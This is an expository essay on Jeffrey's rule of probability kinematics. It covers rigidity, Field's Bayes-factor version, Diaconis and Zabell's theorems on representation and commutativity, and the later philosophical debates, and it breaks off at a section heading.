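# Jeffrey's rule after 1965: Field's reformulation, Diaconis and Zabell's theorems, and Pearl's virtual evidence

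## What Jeffrey's rule does and when it may be used

Jeffrey's rule is a method for revising probabilities when new evidence makes some possibilities more likely and others less so, but makes none of them certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set it out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and philosophers also call it Jeffrey conditioning or probability kinematics. It belongs to the Bayesian theory of belief, in which a probability measures how confident a person is. Someone who gives probability .3 to rain tomorrow would regard 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains.

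Hartry Field, also a philosopher, restated the rule in 1978 in terms of the strength of the evidence, because under Jeffrey's version the order of two updates can change the result. In *Updating Subjective Probability* (1982), the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved theorems on when the rule applies and how it behaves. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later devised virtual evidence, a way to enter uncertain observations in Bayesian networks, which are graphical models of many variables. All this work depends on one condition, which anyone applying the rule has to check first.

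### From certain to uncertain evidence

The standard Bayesian method for updating probabilities is strict conditioning. Let P be a person's old probabilities and Q the new ones. If the person learns for certain that E is true, then for each A, Q(A) equals P(A | E), the old probability of A given E, which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). For example, a player who learns that a card drawn from a full pack is a heart raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/13.

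Jeffrey objected that experience seldom supplies a suitable E. "The senses are not telegraph lines," he wrote in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983), and often people cannot formulate a sentence that captures what they learned from the experience. He found the same point in Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher of the 1920s. A person who seems to remember something, but is not sure, has some ground for believing it but no certainty from which to calculate how much.

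In his best-known example, someone inspects a piece of cloth by candlelight. Before looking, the person gives probability .30 to green, .30 to blue and .40 to violet. The cloth seems green, but the person isn't certain, and the probabilities become .70, .25 and .05. The chance that the cloth will sell tomorrow is .4 if it is green or blue, and .8 if it is violet.

| Colour | Old probability | New probability | Chance of sale given the colour |
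|---|---|---|---|
| Green | .30 | .70 | .4 |
| Blue | .30 | .25 | .4 |
| Violet | .40 | .05 | .8 |

The three colours form a partition: a set of mutually exclusive possibilities, exactly one of which is true. The new probabilities .70, .25 and .05 are the target probabilities, which the update must give to the members of the partition. Jeffrey's rule extends the change to everything else. For a partition E₁, …, Eₙ and any proposition A,

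Q(A) = Q(E₁)P(A | E₁) + … + Q(Eₙ)P(A | Eₙ).

The new probability of A is an average of its old conditional probabilities, weighted by the target probabilities. Before the inspection, the probability of a sale was .30 × .4 + .30 × .4 + .40 × .8 = .56. Afterwards it is .70 × .4 + .25 × .4 + .05 × .8 = .42. The candlelight inspection made a sale less likely only because it made violet less likely.

### Rigidity

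Jeffrey's rule follows from a single assumption, that Q(A | Eᵢ) = P(A | Eᵢ) for every A and every Eᵢ. Any coherent set of probabilities obeys the law of total probability, so the new ones satisfy Q(A) = Q(E₁)Q(A | E₁) + … + Q(Eₙ)Q(A | Eₙ). This formula alone doesn't determine Q(A) from the old probabilities and the new Q(Eᵢ), because it also contains the new conditional probabilities. The assumption lets us replace those with the old ones, which gives Jeffrey's rule. Conversely, applying the rule to the proposition "A and Eᵢ" and dividing by Q(Eᵢ) gives the assumption. Jeffrey named this assumption rigidity, and Diaconis and Zabell call it condition (J).

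Strict conditioning also assumes rigidity. Jeffrey showed that it is correct exactly when the person becomes certain of E and leaves all probabilities conditional on E unchanged. Textbooks tend to state the first condition and omit the second. Jeffrey held that neither rule is always right, and that neither is justified by results showing that the new distribution is in some sense the closest to the old one. Jeffrey's rule is justified only when rigidity holds, and then coherence alone is enough to justify it.

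Whether rigidity holds must be judged case by case. In the cloth example, it holds if the inspection taught nothing about the sale except through the colour. If the candle also revealed a stain, the chance of selling a green cloth would no longer be .4, and .42 would be the wrong answer. Rigidity is a claim about the new probabilities, so no calculation from the old ones can settle whether it holds.

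In 2010 the philosophers Leitgeb and Pettigrew reached the same conclusion by a different argument. They tried to derive the Bayesian rules from the norm that people should make their degrees of belief as accurate as they can. They found that Jeffrey's rule violates this norm unless one assumes rigidity, and they describe another rule for cases where rigidity is not assumed.

Rigidity always holds on the finest partition, whose members are single complete outcomes, because given a complete outcome, every proposition has probability 1 or 0 both before and after the update. But the rule saves work only on a coarser partition. On the finest one, a person must supply a new probability for every outcome, which, as Jeffrey remarked, is starting from scratch.

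### Four responses to a report on surgery

Diaconis and Zabell compare the rule with its competitors in a medical example. A doctor is thinking about three future operations of a new kind. Each will succeed (1) or fail (0), so there are eight possible outcomes, from 000 to 111, and the doctor has a probability for each. A colleague then reports that another hospital has performed the operation 100 times, with 80 successes. The report matters, but it is not an event made up of these eight outcomes, so the doctor cannot condition on it directly.

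One response is complete reassessment, in which the doctor sets the old probabilities aside and assigns eight new ones by whatever method produced the first set. This is always possible, but it gives the doctor no guidance and makes no use of earlier thinking.

Retrospective conditioning is strictly Bayesian. The doctor pretends not to have heard the report, imagines a larger space that includes the reports the colleague might have made, assigns probabilities over that space and then conditions on the actual report. This is difficult because the doctor must judge how likely the report was beforehand under each outcome, after already hearing it.

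If the doctor regards the three future operations and the 100 past ones as exchangeable, the larger space is easy to construct. Trials are exchangeable when the probability of a sequence of outcomes depends only on the number of successes in it. If all long-run success rates are equally likely at the start, standard calculations give each number of successes among the three operations an old probability of 1/4. After the report, three successes have a probability of about .50, two .38, one .10 and none .01. But this treats the other hospital's patients and surgeons as interchangeable with the doctor's own, which is a strong assumption.

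Jeffrey's rule requires a weaker assumption: the doctor need only judge that the three future operations are exchangeable among themselves, both before and after the report. The partition is then by number of successes. Given two successes, the outcomes 110, 101 and 011 each had probability 1/3 and still do, so rigidity holds. A doctor who suspects that the other hospital had easier patients might assign new probabilities of .40 to three successes, .38 to two, .17 to one and .05 to none. The rule then gives 110 a probability of .38/3, or about .13, and raises the probability that the first operation succeeds from .50 to .71.

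The rule's main weakness as a method is that it does not produce the four target probabilities. The doctor has to judge how much the 80 successes elsewhere should affect them, and also whether exchangeability still holds. If the colleague had added that most of the failures came early, while the surgeons were learning, the doctor might now think 011 more likely than 110, and the number of successes would no longer be a suitable partition.

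### What can be represented, and what is real

A defender of strict conditioning can reply that uncertain evidence is only certain evidence about something the original space left out. Let P be the old distribution and Q the new one, over a finite or countable set of outcomes. By Diaconis and Zabell's Theorem 2.1, Q can come from P by strict conditioning in some larger space if and only if there is a number B such that no outcome's new probability exceeds B times its old one.

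Both halves have short proofs. If conditioning on an event E of probability e produced Q, then no outcome's probability can have grown by a factor of more than 1/e, so 1/e serves as the bound. Conversely, given a bound B, we can add to the space an event E whose probability, given each outcome, is that outcome's ratio Q/P divided by B. Conditioning on E then gives exactly Q. For the cloth, the ratios are 7/3 for green, 5/6 for blue and 1/8 for violet. With B = 7/3, E has probability 1 if the cloth is green, about .36 if it is blue and about .05 if it is violet.

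With finitely many outcomes, the ratio of new to old probability always has a bound, unless the person gives positive probability to something that previously had none. With infinitely many outcomes, the ratio can be unbounded even when every old probability is positive. Suppose the old probabilities of the numbers 1, 2, 3, … are 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, and the new ones are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The ratio for the number n is then 2ⁿ/3, which grows without limit. Conditioning on an event of positive probability, even in a larger space, could not have produced this change.

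So in ordinary cases the defender can always find an event to condition on. Diaconis and Zabell still doubt that this event corresponds to anything in the person's mind, and they explain why with the example of a Shakespeare recording. The listener knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and thinks the two about equally likely. In Jeffrey's retelling, hearing the voice makes the listener about .9 sure that it is Gielgud. Definite features of the sound caused the change, but the listener cannot list them, would not recognise a correct list, and had no prior probability for hearing them. Diaconis and Zabell call the assignment of such priors to many kinds of sensory experience "forced, unrealistic, or impossible". The theorem does not remove this difficulty, because its proof constructs the added event from the new probabilities, which the listener must already have.

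Jeffrey's rule needs none of this, and rigidity is easy to accept here. Jeffrey takes the hypothesis that the reader loved Vivien Leigh. The listener thinks this likely if the reader is Olivier, who married her, and unlikely if he is Gielgud. Hearing the voice gives the listener no reason to change either opinion. If these two conditional probabilities are .8 and .1, the probability of the hypothesis falls from .45 to .17.

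Theorem 2.2 is the counterpart for Jeffrey's rule of Theorem 2.1 on strict conditioning. If P and Q give positive probability to the same outcomes, there is always a coarsest partition on which Jeffrey's rule leads from P to Q. This partition groups together outcomes with the same ratio Q/P. Within each group, every probability has changed by the same factor, so the conditional probabilities given that group are unchanged. Any other partition that works must divide these groups further, because rigidity requires the ratio to be constant within each member.

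Statisticians call this construction a minimal sufficient statistic. A statistic is sufficient for a family of distributions if, given its value, the data have the same distribution under every member of the family. Rigidity is this condition for the family containing only P and Q. In the surgery example, the number of successes is sufficient for the same reason as in ordinary coin-tossing. Someone who has not yet formed new opinions cannot use the theorem to choose a partition, because calculating the ratios requires Q. If every outcome has a different ratio, the coarsest partition puts each outcome in its own cell, so the rule saves no work.

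### Choosing the wrong partition

The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg has argued that rigidity prevents people from taking back a conclusion when they discover that the evidence was unreliable. His example is a jelly bean that looks red in a room whose lighting turns out to be red. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a fifth of the beans are red, and there is a .1 chance that the light is red, whatever the colour of the bean. Every bean looks red in red light. In ordinary light, all the red beans look red, and so does one in twenty of the others. When someone sees a bean that looks red, their probability that it is red should rise from .20 to .63. If they then learn that the light is red, it should fall back to .20, because in red light a bean's appearance is no evidence of its colour.

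Jeffrey's rule on the partition "red" and "not red" cannot produce that fall in probability. The colour of the light was independent of the colour of the bean before the observation, and rigidity on this partition keeps the two independent. Learning about the light afterwards therefore leaves the probability that the bean is red at .63.

In the 2013 blog post *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, Wolfgang Schwarz replies that the changed conditional probabilities show the partition was wrong. He accepts that this counts against the usual examples too, since a person looking at a tablecloth in dim light should update on a much finer partition than hypotheses about its colour alone. Theorem 2.2 gives the coarsest suitable partition for the jelly bean. The probabilities of three of the four combinations of bean colour and light rise by the same factor, and only the probability of "not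 red, in ordinary light" falls, so the partition consists of that combination and everything else. Although it has only two members, few people would have thought of it without doing the calculation.

McGrew replies in *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) that Weisberg's argument assumes every probability in the example is rigid on the colour of the bean, which someone updating a particular proposition need not assume. On this view, the candlelight calculation is sound for the sale of the cloth, though the same partition would not work for a question about the candle. This seems the more practical answer, but it requires checking rigidity again for each new question.

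In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) rejects rigidity even when a person learns something for certain. He imagines that Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin, and that an observer learns that Al's or Betty's landed heads. Strict conditioning raises the probability of three heads from 1/8 to 1/6. But if the observer learned this by seeing one of those two coins land heads, without knowing whose it was, while the other stayed hidden, the hidden coin still has an even chance of being heads, and three heads should have probability 1/4. The probability that Al's and Betty's coins both landed heads, given that at least one did, has then risen from 1/3 to 1/2, so rigidity fails. Yablo therefore extends Jeffrey's rule to account for how the proposition probably came to be true.

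The orthodox answer is that the observer learned more than "Al's or Betty's" and should condition on all of it. Yablo replies that a full description of how someone learned a thing would be bafflingly complex, but in this case "the coin on the left landed heads" is enough, and conditioning on it gives 1/4. His reply is stronger in a variant where the observer glimpses heads twice and has to judge from the look of the glimpses whether they were of the same coin, which is the Olivier and Gielgud problem again.

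### Whether people keep conditional probabilities fixed

Rigidity is a norm, but Zhao and Osherson (2010), in *Updating beliefs in light of uncertain evidence*, tested whether people's opinions follow it. They collected probability estimates for the events in Jeffrey's candlelight example. A further experiment used two scenarios, one in which fixed conditional probabilities seemed justified and one in which they did not. The answers conformed roughly to Jeffrey's principle, and a repeat of the further experiment with 330 people recruited online gave much the same results.

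Later work by Zhao and Osherson, *Category-based updating* (2014), found a systematic departure from strict conditioning when the evidence is certain. They showed 41 Princeton undergraduates rapid random draws from eight objects that differed in colour, shape and line texture. After 100 draws, the students estimated the probability that each object was a hidden 101st draw. They then learned that one object was not the hidden one, and gave new estimates. Strict conditioning scales up the seven remaining probabilities by the same factor. The alternative is to hold the probability of a salient category, such as the blue objects, fixed and share out the eliminated object's probability among the others in that category.

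When the excluded object came from the more probable category, the students' answers were closer to the alternative in 91 of 131 trials, and in 57 of them the category's total did not change at all. When it came from the less probable category, their answers were closer to strict conditioning in 78 of 124 trials. The margins were small, with average errors of .165 against .181 in the first kind of trial. Zhao and Osherson think people probably compromise between the two methods.

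In Jeffrey's terms, many of the students behaved as if they had to preserve the category's probability. This could be reasonable if they supposed that the experimenter had deliberately picked an undrawn object from the larger category to exclude, because that category's total probability should then stay about the same. But the same supposition about the smaller category would also have kept its total fixed, and in that case the students leaned towards strict conditioning.

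## Measuring the strength of evidence so that order does not matter

In *A Note on Jeffrey Conditionalization* (1978), Field objected that the target probabilities in Jeffrey's rule do not measure what an experience alone contributes. If an experience changes someone's probability for E from p to q, then q depends on both the experience and p. For example, two people who see the same cloth by the same candle can arrive at different values of q because one of them had already heard that it was green.

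The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had made a similar point in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. He observed that the new probabilities depend on all of a person's evidence, old and new, as the mathematician Carl Wagner recounts in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* (2022). Field found a way to separate the effect of the new evidence from that of the old.

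### Field's parameter

Field's measure uses odds. The odds on E are its probability divided by the probability of not-E, so a probability of .8 means odds of 4. The Bayes factor is the new odds divided by the old odds. Field's parameter α is half its natural logarithm:

α = ½ log [ (q / (1 − q)) / (p / (1 − p)) ].

With α as the input, Jeffrey's rule for the partition of E and not-E becomes

Q(A) = [e^α P(A and E) + e^(−α) P(A and not-E)] / [e^α P(E) + e^(−α) P(not-E)].

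The top line multiplies the probability of the cases where E is true by e^α, and that of the other cases by e^(−α). The bottom line rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Because all the E cases get the same weight, their proportions stay the same, as rigidity requires. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the result, and this ratio, e^(2α), is the Bayes factor.

When α is 0, both weights are 1 and nothing changes. A positive α raises the probability of E and a negative one lowers it. If the probability of E starts between 0 and 1, it approaches 1 as α grows, but no finite α makes E certain.

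For a larger partition, each member's weight is the geometric mean of its Bayes factors against all the members, itself included. In Jeffrey's candlelight example, the weights are about 3.74 for green, 1.34 for blue and .20 for violet. Logarithms of Bayes factors were already in use before 1978. The philosopher Stephen Petersen (2008) notes in *Comments on Carl Wagner's Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity* that Alan Turing and I. J. Good used them to measure evidence at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre.

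Field's version has an advantage when someone updates twice. Suppose someone starts with a probability of .5 for E. One experience alone would raise it to .8, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of 4, and another alone would raise it to .7, which corresponds to a factor of 7/3.

| Input | After the first update | After the second update |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt .8, then .7 | .80 | .70 |
| Adopt .7, then .8 | .70 | .80 |
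| Factor 4, then 7/3 | .80 | .90 |
| Factor 7/3, then 4 | .70 | .90 |

When updates are specified as target probabilities, the later update replaces the earlier one. When they are specified as Bayes factors, the odds become 4 × 7/3 = 28/3 in either order, a probability of 28/31, or about .90.

The same holds for updates on different questions. If one experience bears on E and another on F, we multiply the old probability of each of the four combinations of E and F by a weight for E and a weight for F, and the order of multiplication makes no difference. Updates with fixed target probabilities commute only under a special condition that Diaconis and Zabell identified.

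### Garber's repeated glimpses

Field wanted α to represent the direct effect of a sensory stimulus, so that each kind of experience would have its own fixed value. In *Field and Jeffrey Conditionalization* (1980), the philosopher Daniel Garber objected that someone could then become nearly certain of a ball's colour by glancing at it repeatedly in bad light. If the first glimpse raises their probability that the ball is blue from .3 to .4, α is .2209. If they glance again and have exactly the same experience, the same α applies and the probability rises to .5091 (Garber's text misprints this figure). After nine such glimpses it is .9581.

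The natural reply is that repeated glimpses are not independent evidence. A Bayes factor can be read as how many times more probable the experience is if the ball is blue than if it is not. If dim light makes grey balls look bluish, it will do so at every glance. After the first glimpse, the person should expect the second to look the same whatever the ball's colour, so the second has a Bayes factor close to 1. A flickering lamp might instead cause errors that vary independently from one glance to the next, in which case nine glimpses would justify .9581.

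This reply gives the right answer about the ball, but it contradicts Field's interpretation of α. The first and ninth glimpses are identical as experiences, yet α is .2209 for the first and near 0 for the ninth. So α depends on what the person has already seen as well as on the stimulus.

Schwarz argues in *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* that even adding the person's current probabilities may not determine the size of the update. Someone who gives probability .4 to a hypothesis about colour might have reached that figure through an identical glimpse a moment ago, through a different experience or through none, and the right response to a new glimpse differs between these cases. Remembering the earlier glimpse would help only if the person could describe the experience precisely enough, and Jeffrey devised his rule for people who cannot.

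Garber also argued that, under Field's rule, the new degree of belief in E is not a direct effect of experience, because it depends on the old one and therefore on whatever reasons the person had for it. This is a good objection to Field's account of what α measures. It is a weaker objection to the rule itself, which requires only rigidity, and rigidity can hold whether or not the change in E was direct.

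### Identical learning as identical Bayes factors

Wagner kept Field's mathematics but dropped the claim about stimuli. In *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002), he argued that two people have learned the same thing when their Bayes factors, rather than their new probabilities, are the same. He answered Garber, in a line Petersen quotes, that "we learn nothing new from repeated glances", so the Bayes factor for every glance after the first is 1.

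Wagner proved that two updates commute if each has the same Bayes factors in both orders, and that the converse holds with one qualification. Suppose Ann updates on E and then on F, Ben does so in the reverse order, and they start and finish with the same probabilities. Updating on F multiplies the probabilities of "E and F" and "not-E and F" by the same number, so it leaves their ratio unchanged. The ratio therefore changes only by the Bayes factor of the update on E. Since Ann and Ben start and finish with the same ratio, their Bayes factors for E are equal. The same argument works for F.

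This result requires both combinations to have positive probability, which excludes two updates on the same proposition. For two such updates, factors of 4 and 7/3 have the same combined effect as factors of 2 and 14/3.

Jeffrey tried to simplify Field's scheme by using relevance quotients, which are new probabilities divided by old ones. Wagner's 2022 note corrects an error in that attempt. In Jeffrey's example, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities .1, .2, .3 and .4. An update raises the probability of "1 or 2" from .3 to .5. A second update then changes the probability of "1 or 4" from 19/42 to 1/2, a quotient of 21/19, and the probability of "2 or 3" from 23/42 to 1/2, a quotient of 21/23.

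To reverse the order, Jeffrey applied these last two quotients to the original distribution, where "1 or 4" and "2 or 3" each have probability .5. The results, 21/38 and 21/46, add up to 441/437, which is slightly more than 1, so they cannot be the probabilities of these two alternatives. The difficulty is that a relevance quotient can apply only to some old probabilities. For example, a probability above .5 cannot double. Odds have no upper limit, so any Bayes factor can apply to any odds.

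Jeffrey's remedy was to rescale the results so that they add up to 1. He and Wagner discussed it in the late 1990s, but Jeffrey never published it. After rescaling, the relevance quotients differ between the two orders, but the Bayes factor for "1 or 4" against "2 or 3" is 23/19 in both.

Petersen discusses a more serious test of Wagner's definition, an example from Frank Döring. One person is nearly sure that a shirt is blue, and another is nearly sure that it is not. They glimpse it under a neon light, and it looks the same bluish green to both. The first person becomes less confident that it is blue, and the second becomes more confident. Their Bayes factors for "blue" are on opposite sides of 1, so by Wagner's definition they did not learn the same thing, although they seem to have had the same experience. Petersen compares Wagner's definition to measuring how far something moved instead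 of the force that pushed it.

A finer partition removes much of the difficulty. Suppose, with invented figures, that the glimpse gives a weight of 1 to blue, 4 to turquoise and .1 to every other colour. If the believer starts with probabilities of .90, .09 and .01, her probability for blue falls to .71. If the doubter starts with .10, .10 and .80, his probability for blue rises to .17. Both have the same Bayes factor between any two of these three possibilities. Their factors for "blue" against "not blue" differ only because they disagreed about what colour the shirt might be if it wasn't blue, so Bayes factors can represent shared learning only on a suitable partition.

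### Whether reversing the numbers reverses the experiences

A different defence keeps Jeffrey's target probabilities. The philosopher Marc Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, argued that reversing the order of the target probabilities does not reverse the order of the experiences behind them. In the table, someone who goes from .5 to .8 and then to .7 reaches .7 through an experience that counts against E, with a Bayes factor of 7/12. In the reverse order, the experience that leads to .7 counts in favour of E, with a factor of 7/3. These can hardly be the same experience, so the different final results do not show that the order of experiences matters.

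Lange applied similar reasoning to a puzzle from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Suppose someone glimpses a crow in dim light and ends up with a low probability that it is black. This seems to count against the hypothesis that all crows are black. Skyrms joked that one could then disconfirm many theories by running around at night. Lange suggested that the crow looks about as any dark object would in that light, so the glimpse should slightly raise the odds that it is black, and that someone who ends up with a low probability has misjudged the effect of the experience.

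Lisa Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, replies that Lange's defence makes the inputs of Jeffrey's rule defective. The rule is at fault either because its inputs do not commute or because the inputs that do commute are of the wrong kind. The contrast with strict conditioning supports Cassell, since a person can learn two propositions in either order and can pass them on to someone with different prior probabilities. But a target probability of .7 is of little use to anyone who does not know the probability it replaced.

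Koundouri, Pittis and Samartzis (2025), in *Uncertain Evidence and the Order of Updates*, warn econometricians that two agents with identical priors and the same total evidence can disagree if they process it in different orders. Lange could answer that the agents' evidence was not really the same, but an analyst given only a list of target probabilities cannot check this. The physicists Liu, Sekatski and Scarani (2026), in *Quantum Belief Characterization*, likewise hold that uncertain evidence of this kind "does not represent objective data" and has meaning only relative to the agent's current beliefs.

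In some cases the order of experiences should matter. The philosopher of probability Roger Rosenkrantz imagined a child who has knocked over a jar of paint and is watching a parent's face. The child is reassured if the parent scowls and then laughs, but not if the parent laughs and then scowls. Lange held that a scowl turning into a laugh is different evidence from a laugh turning into a scowl. Petersen finds this too simple, since a video of one could be a video of the other played backwards.

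We can analyze the case with Bayes factors without settling that dispute. Laughter before the scowl indicates something different from laughter after it, so its Bayes factor differs between the two sequences, and the sequences need not lead to the same result. In a contrasting case from Döring, someone locates an explosion in an aircraft by noting which rows of seats are intact, and the order in which they notice the rows should make no difference.

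### Background beliefs

In *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009), Weisberg argued that order-independence conflicts with holism, the view that what an experience supports depends on background beliefs. His jelly bean example shows the conflict. With the figures used earlier, a bean's looking red has a Bayes factor of about 6.9 for someone unsure about the light, and raises the probability that the bean is red from .20 to .63. For someone who already knows the light is red, the Bayes factor is 1, so the probability does not change.

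If the partition is "red" and "not red", a person who looks first and learns about the light later stays at .63, because rigidity keeps the colour and the light independent. A person who learns about the light first ends at .20. Using the factor 6.9 both times would make the order irrelevant, but would ignore what the person knows about the light.

Weisberg's argument from order assumes that each experience always comes with the same partition. Schwarz questions this assumption in *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*. If someone knows that a cloth is green but not what the lighting is like, looking at the cloth may tell them about the lighting rather than about its color.

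The finer partition described earlier also answers the objection. Suppose the look gives a weight of .05 to "not red, in ordinary light" and a weight of 1 to the other three combinations of colour and light. These weights are the same before and after the person learns about the light, so both orders end at a probability of .20. The Bayes factor for "red" against "not red" can vary with opinions about the light, as holism requires. However, the partition must include everything that might make the look misleading, and people seldom have a complete list.

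Other philosophers disagree about whether the rule needs replacing. In *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, Dmitri Gallow accepts that neither strict conditioning nor Jeffrey's rule covers evidence whose significance depends on background theory, and proposes a new rule that does. In *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, Franz Huber (2014) denies that Weisberg's argument raises a problem for Jeffrey's rule or for two rival theories of belief to which Weisberg had extended it.

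### Adopting another person's opinion

Pettigrew and Weisberg use order-independence in *Jeffrey Pooling* (2025) to argue for a particular way of responding to other people's opinions. In their example, a reader is 40% confident that a candidate will win an election, then reads a column by someone equally competent and well informed who puts the chance at 80%. An obvious compromise is to average the two figures, giving 60%, and use Jeffrey's rule to revise everything else, such as the chance that the reader's party will win a majority.

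The problem arises when the reader turns to a second column. Georgi Gardiner, in *The Commutativity of Evidence*, had already argued that compromising with several equally competent people in turn, as philosophers usually understand it, gives a result that depends on the order. Suppose the reader gives probability .3 to both of two candidates winning, .1 to only the first, .2 to only the second and .4 to neither. Another columnist gives the second candidate 60%. If the reader splits the difference each time, the second candidate's probability ends at .59 if the reader takes that column last and .63 if first.

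Pettigrew and Weisberg recommend multiplying the odds instead. The reader's odds on the first candidate are 2/3 and the columnist's are 4, so the product is 8/3, which corresponds to a probability of 8/11, or about 73%. This is Field's rule with the columnist's odds as the Bayes factor. In the example with two columns, the second candidate ends at 21/29, or about 72%, in either order.

They also prove that multiplying odds is the only method that always commutes, given four conditions:

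- Combining an opinion of 50% with a higher opinion gives a higher result than combining it with a lower one.
- Two opinions of 50% combine to give 50%.
- The result does not jump suddenly as an opinion changes gradually.
- Exchanging the two opinions makes no difference.

The last condition is needed to exclude rules such as never changing one's mind, which also commutes. This condition is reasonable only if neither person is better informed or more competent. The theorem also assumes that the result depends only on the two probabilities. Pettigrew and Weisberg acknowledge that other things can matter, including what the reader thinks the columnist's opinion is based on, and they do not claim that multiplying odds is always best.

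That assumption is a serious limitation, because a columnist's probability mixes prior opinion with evidence, as Field said of q. Suppose the reader and the columnist both know only that a fifth of such candidates win, so each gives this candidate a 20% chance, or odds of 1/4. Multiplying their odds gives 1/16, a probability of about 6%, although neither has any evidence that this candidate is weaker than the rest. If each had instead started at 50% and reached 20% through separate evidence, 6% would be correct.

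## Adopting new probabilities on two questions at once

When two updates concern the same question, the later target probability replaces the earlier one. When they concern different questions, a person may want to keep both target probabilities. Diaconis and Zabell worked out when applying Jeffrey's rule twice achieves this, and when the order of the updates matters.

### Four suspects

In their example, one of four defendants is a thief, and each initially has a .25 probability of being the thief. Evidence then gives a probability of .8 that the thief is left-handed, and further evidence gives a probability of .7 that the thief is a woman.

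| Defendant | Start | Handedness first | Then sex | Sex first | Then handedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, left-handed woman | .25 | .40 | .56 | .35 | .56 |
| b, left-handed man | .25 | .40 | .24 | .15 | .24 |
| c, right-handed woman | .25 | .10 | .14 | .35 | .14 |
| d, right-handed man | .25 | .10 | .06 | .15 | .06 |

The two orders agree because handedness and sex are independent among these defendants. Updating on handedness leaves the probability of a woman at .5, and updating on sex leaves the probability of a left-hander at .5.

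Diaconis and Zabell call two partitions Jeffrey independent, for given target probabilities, if updating on either one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. By their Theorem 3.2, updating on both partitions gives the same result in either order exactly when this condition holds. To see why, let the partitions be E₁, E₂, … with targets pᵢ and F₁, F₂, … with targets qⱼ. Let P_E and P_F be the results of updating on the E partition alone and on the F partition alone.

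Updating on E and then F multiplies the probability of "Eᵢ and Fⱼ" by pᵢ/P(Eᵢ) and then by qⱼ/P_E(Fⱼ). The reverse order multiplies it by qⱼ/P(Fⱼ) and then by pᵢ/P_F(Eᵢ). The results are equal if P_E(Fⱼ)P(Eᵢ) = P_F(Eᵢ)P(Fⱼ) for every i and j. Summing both sides over j gives P(Eᵢ) = P_F(Eᵢ), and summing over i gives P_E(Fⱼ) = P(Fⱼ).

The proof cancels the targets and the old probability of each combination, so none of these can be zero. Strict conditioning sets some targets to zero, so it is an exception. Someone who learns E and F for certain reaches the same distribution in either order, even if learning E makes F more likely.

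Partitions that are independent in the ordinary sense are Jeffrey independent for all targets, but dependent partitions can be Jeffrey independent for particular targets. Suppose the getaway car was red, blue or white and the thief lives in the north, south or east. Red cars are more common in the north, and blue cars are more common in the south to the same degree. If evidence makes red and blue less likely by equal amounts, the two associations cancel and the probabilities of the districts stay the same. The partition being updated needs at least three members for this to happen, because if it has only two, any change to their probabilities will affect the other partition unless the partitions are independent.

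### When one order misses a target

In Diaconis and Zabell's example of failure, E and F are dependent. The targets are 1/2 for E and 7/15 for F.

| Combination | Old probability | E first, then F | F first, then E |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | 1/8 | 1/6 | .152 |
| E and not-F | 1/4 | 1/3 | .348 |
| Not-E and F | 3/8 | 3/10 | .284 |
| Not-E and not-F | 1/4 | 1/5 | .216 |
| Total for E | 3/8 | 1/2 | .500 |
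| Total for F | 1/2 | 7/15 | .436 |

If we update on E first, the probability of F happens to become exactly 7/15, so updating on F changes nothing and the final distribution meets both targets. If we update on F first, its probability becomes 7/15, but updating on E then lowers it to .436.

Diaconis and Zabell nevertheless conclude that "noncommutativity is not a real problem for successive Jeffrey updating", because by their Theorem 3.1 the two orders of updating give the same distribution if each ends with both sets of targets met. They derive the theorem from a result the mathematician Imre Csiszár proved in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (1975), but there is also a short direct proof.

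Let Q and R be the two final distributions. Each comes from P by multiplying the probability of every combination by one weight for its E member and one for its F member. So log(Q/R) is the sum of one term that depends only on the E member and another that depends only on the F member. Since Q and R have the same totals on both partitions, the sum of (Q − R) log(Q/R) over all combinations is zero. But Q − R and log(Q/R) always have the same sign, so no term in this sum is negative. Every term must therefore be zero, so Q equals R.

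So if the two orders give different results, at least one of them misses a target probability. A person who now gives F a probability of 7/15 can't accept the right-hand column, however it was reached. The middle column is acceptable if rigidity held at both steps, even though the other order fails. Rigidity is awkward to check here, though, because the person already holds both new opinions and has to judge the step on E as if they had no evidence about F.

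This conclusion applies to someone who holds both sets of targets at the same time. It doesn't apply to someone whose probability for a single proposition goes to .8 and later to .7, because no distribution meets both targets. It also doesn't answer Field's objection that a target mixes the new evidence with the old. If the inputs are fixed Bayes factors instead, the order of the updates never matters, but the final probabilities may not match either target.

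### Whether the targets are consistent

Before looking for a distribution that meets both sets of targets, a person should check that one exists. If defendant a, the only left-handed woman, has an alibi, then the thief can't be both left-handed and a woman. Probabilities of .8 for left-handed and .7 for a woman are then incoherent, because they add up to 1.5, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities can't add up to more than 1.

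Theorem 4.1 turns this observation into a complete test when there are finitely or countably many outcomes. Whenever a set A made up of members of one partition has no outcome in common with a set B made up of members of the other, the targets for A and B must add up to no more than 1. This condition is clearly necessary, and Diaconis and Zabell use a 1965 theorem by Volker Strassen to show that it is also sufficient. If every combination of members is possible, any two sets of targets pass the test.

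If the targets are consistent, many distributions usually satisfy them. One option is to treat the two questions as independent and multiply the targets. For the suspects this gives .8 × .7 = .56 for defendant a, as before. In the example of failure it gives 7/30 for "E and F" instead of 1/6, because multiplying discards the old association between E and F.

### Jeffrey's rule as the smallest change

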